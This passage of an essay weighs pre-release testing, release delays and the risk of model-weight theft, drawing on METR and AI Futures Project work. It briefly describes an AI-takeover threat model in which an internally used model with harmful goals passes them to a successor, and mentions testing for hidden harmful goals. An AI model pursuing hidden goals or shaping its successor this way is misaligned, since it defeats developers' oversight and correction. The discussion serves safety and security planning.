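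METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before staff start using the model widely, and secure the weights of their current models before building stronger ones. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, because such tests can prevent other harms, such as customers using the model for cybercrime. METR argues that tests before release come too late to reduce the risk of theft, but it does not claim that they increase it.

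*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends that companies not delay a release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The essay comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, but its author writes in a personal capacity. It is mainly about AI systems taking over, or helping a small group of people do so, and mentions theft only in passing.

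In its main scenario, a company uses an unreleased model to do AI research and build a more capable successor. If the first model has harmful goals, it can pass them on to the next one. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be too late to correct the problem. Delaying the first model's release does not prevent this if the company keeps using it internally. Meanwhile, the public, governments and outside researchers know less about what AI can do, and the company gains power over everyone else.

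The advice also makes sense for theft, for a reason the essay does not discuss. Developers usually have another model on the way, so delaying releases without slowing development increases the number of finished but unreleased models that could be stolen. Suppose a company finishes a model every 65 days, roughly the interval between OpenAI's releases in mid-2026. If it holds each for 30 days, it has an unreleased model about 46 per cent of the time. If it holds each for 65 days, it always has one, and if it holds each for 130 days, it always has two. Slowing development reduces the number.

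Slower development puts a company with close rivals at a serious disadvantage, though. For models that can automate AI research, the essay even suggests releasing them to the public before the company uses them for its own research. This would almost eliminate the exclusivity premium, but it would also let rivals use the model for their own research, which the essay describes as plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release.

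### Replies in favour of testing

Tests can show that a model needs stronger protection, as OpenAI's did for Astra. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of 12 published policies covered the security of model weights, and that companies promised stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. A company that does not test for those abilities will not know whether its model needs the stronger protection.

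Longer testing can reduce the total risk of theft before release if it leads the developer to tighten security. Suppose a model would normally wait 60 days, and longer testing extends this to 90. On day 10, a test reveals a dangerous ability, and the developer halves the theft rate for the remaining 80 days. The total risk is then the same as for 50 days at the usual rate, which is less than for the original 60. Any reduction in the rate of more than about 38 per cent would also make the total risk lower than under the original schedule.

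If the result came on day 80 instead, the total risk would equal that of 85 days at the usual rate, so the longer wait would have made a theft before release more likely. The better protection would still help after release. This supports METR's advice to test early, and it also shows that testing and security are not really alternatives.

The calculation above counts only harm from theft, but early release has risks too. It could make a stolen copy less valuable by giving everyone the same dangerous abilities, so attackers would no longer need to steal the model. Safeguards on the public version make this less likely, but building and testing them takes time, which is a large part of the reason developers wait.

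The AI Futures essay concludes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and probably increases misuse in the long term, because society has less chance to adapt. That conclusion is plausible for models that pose little risk of catastrophe, but it is a weak reason to release a model that could help thousands of attackers next month.

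For most models, I think the case for a few more weeks of testing is stronger than the case against it. At the theft rate assumed here, three more weeks add well under one percentage point to the chance of theft, while failing to detect a dangerous ability can leave a model with ordinary protection for its whole life. The case against more testing could be stronger if a government had made stealing a particular model a priority, because the theft rate might then be many times higher. In that case the developer should improve its security first, since the weights would still be on its servers after a fast release.

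### Longer tests with less exposure

Developers can also give testers more time without delaying release as long, for example by starting tests during training. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a model with harmful goals could already cause damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

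The drawback of testing early is that the model keeps changing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that even within 20 business days, it may change so much that the results no longer apply to the version the developer releases. Testers would then have to repeat the most important tests at the end. With early testing, more outsiders also know about the model and have accounts that can reach it months before release.

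Several groups can also test at the same time. If three groups need four weeks each, testing takes 12 weeks one after another but four weeks together. With one account per group, the accounts are open for a combined 12 weeks either way, so the risk that someone misuses one stays about the same, but the time before release is eight weeks shorter.

Parallel testing requires more computing capacity and more of the developer's staff. According to Axios, testers often have to share one connection with a usage cap, and they reach the cap before they can run large tests. The cap makes distillation harder, but it also wastes the testers' time. Groups that work at the same time also have less chance to build on each other's findings.

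Keeping fewer copies of the weights reduces the theft rate itself. A developer could run all tests on a few closely monitored machines, delete checkpoints it no longer needs, and use secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that shield data even from the machine's operator. But fewer machines can run fewer tests in parallel, so testing takes longer. Deleting old checkpoints also makes it harder to repeat a test or find out when a problem began. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think tools such as enclaves still need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

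The most effective measure may be to restrict internal use until the main tests are complete, which would keep the weights on fewer machines. Stix and colleagues recommend testing for hidden harmful goals before internal use, then giving employees different levels of access based on what they need.

Restricting staff use of a model during testing would be a serious disadvantage for companies. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, a figure that Charnock and colleagues cite in their paper on internal deployment. A company would lose some of that benefit every week that it restricted use, while its rivals were free to use their own new models. Testers would also lose a source of evidence, since Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour only after its staff had started using the model for real work. Expanding access gradually, from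 a few testers to a few teams and then to the whole company, would preserve some of that evidence, but each step would give more people and programs access to the model before the tests were finished.
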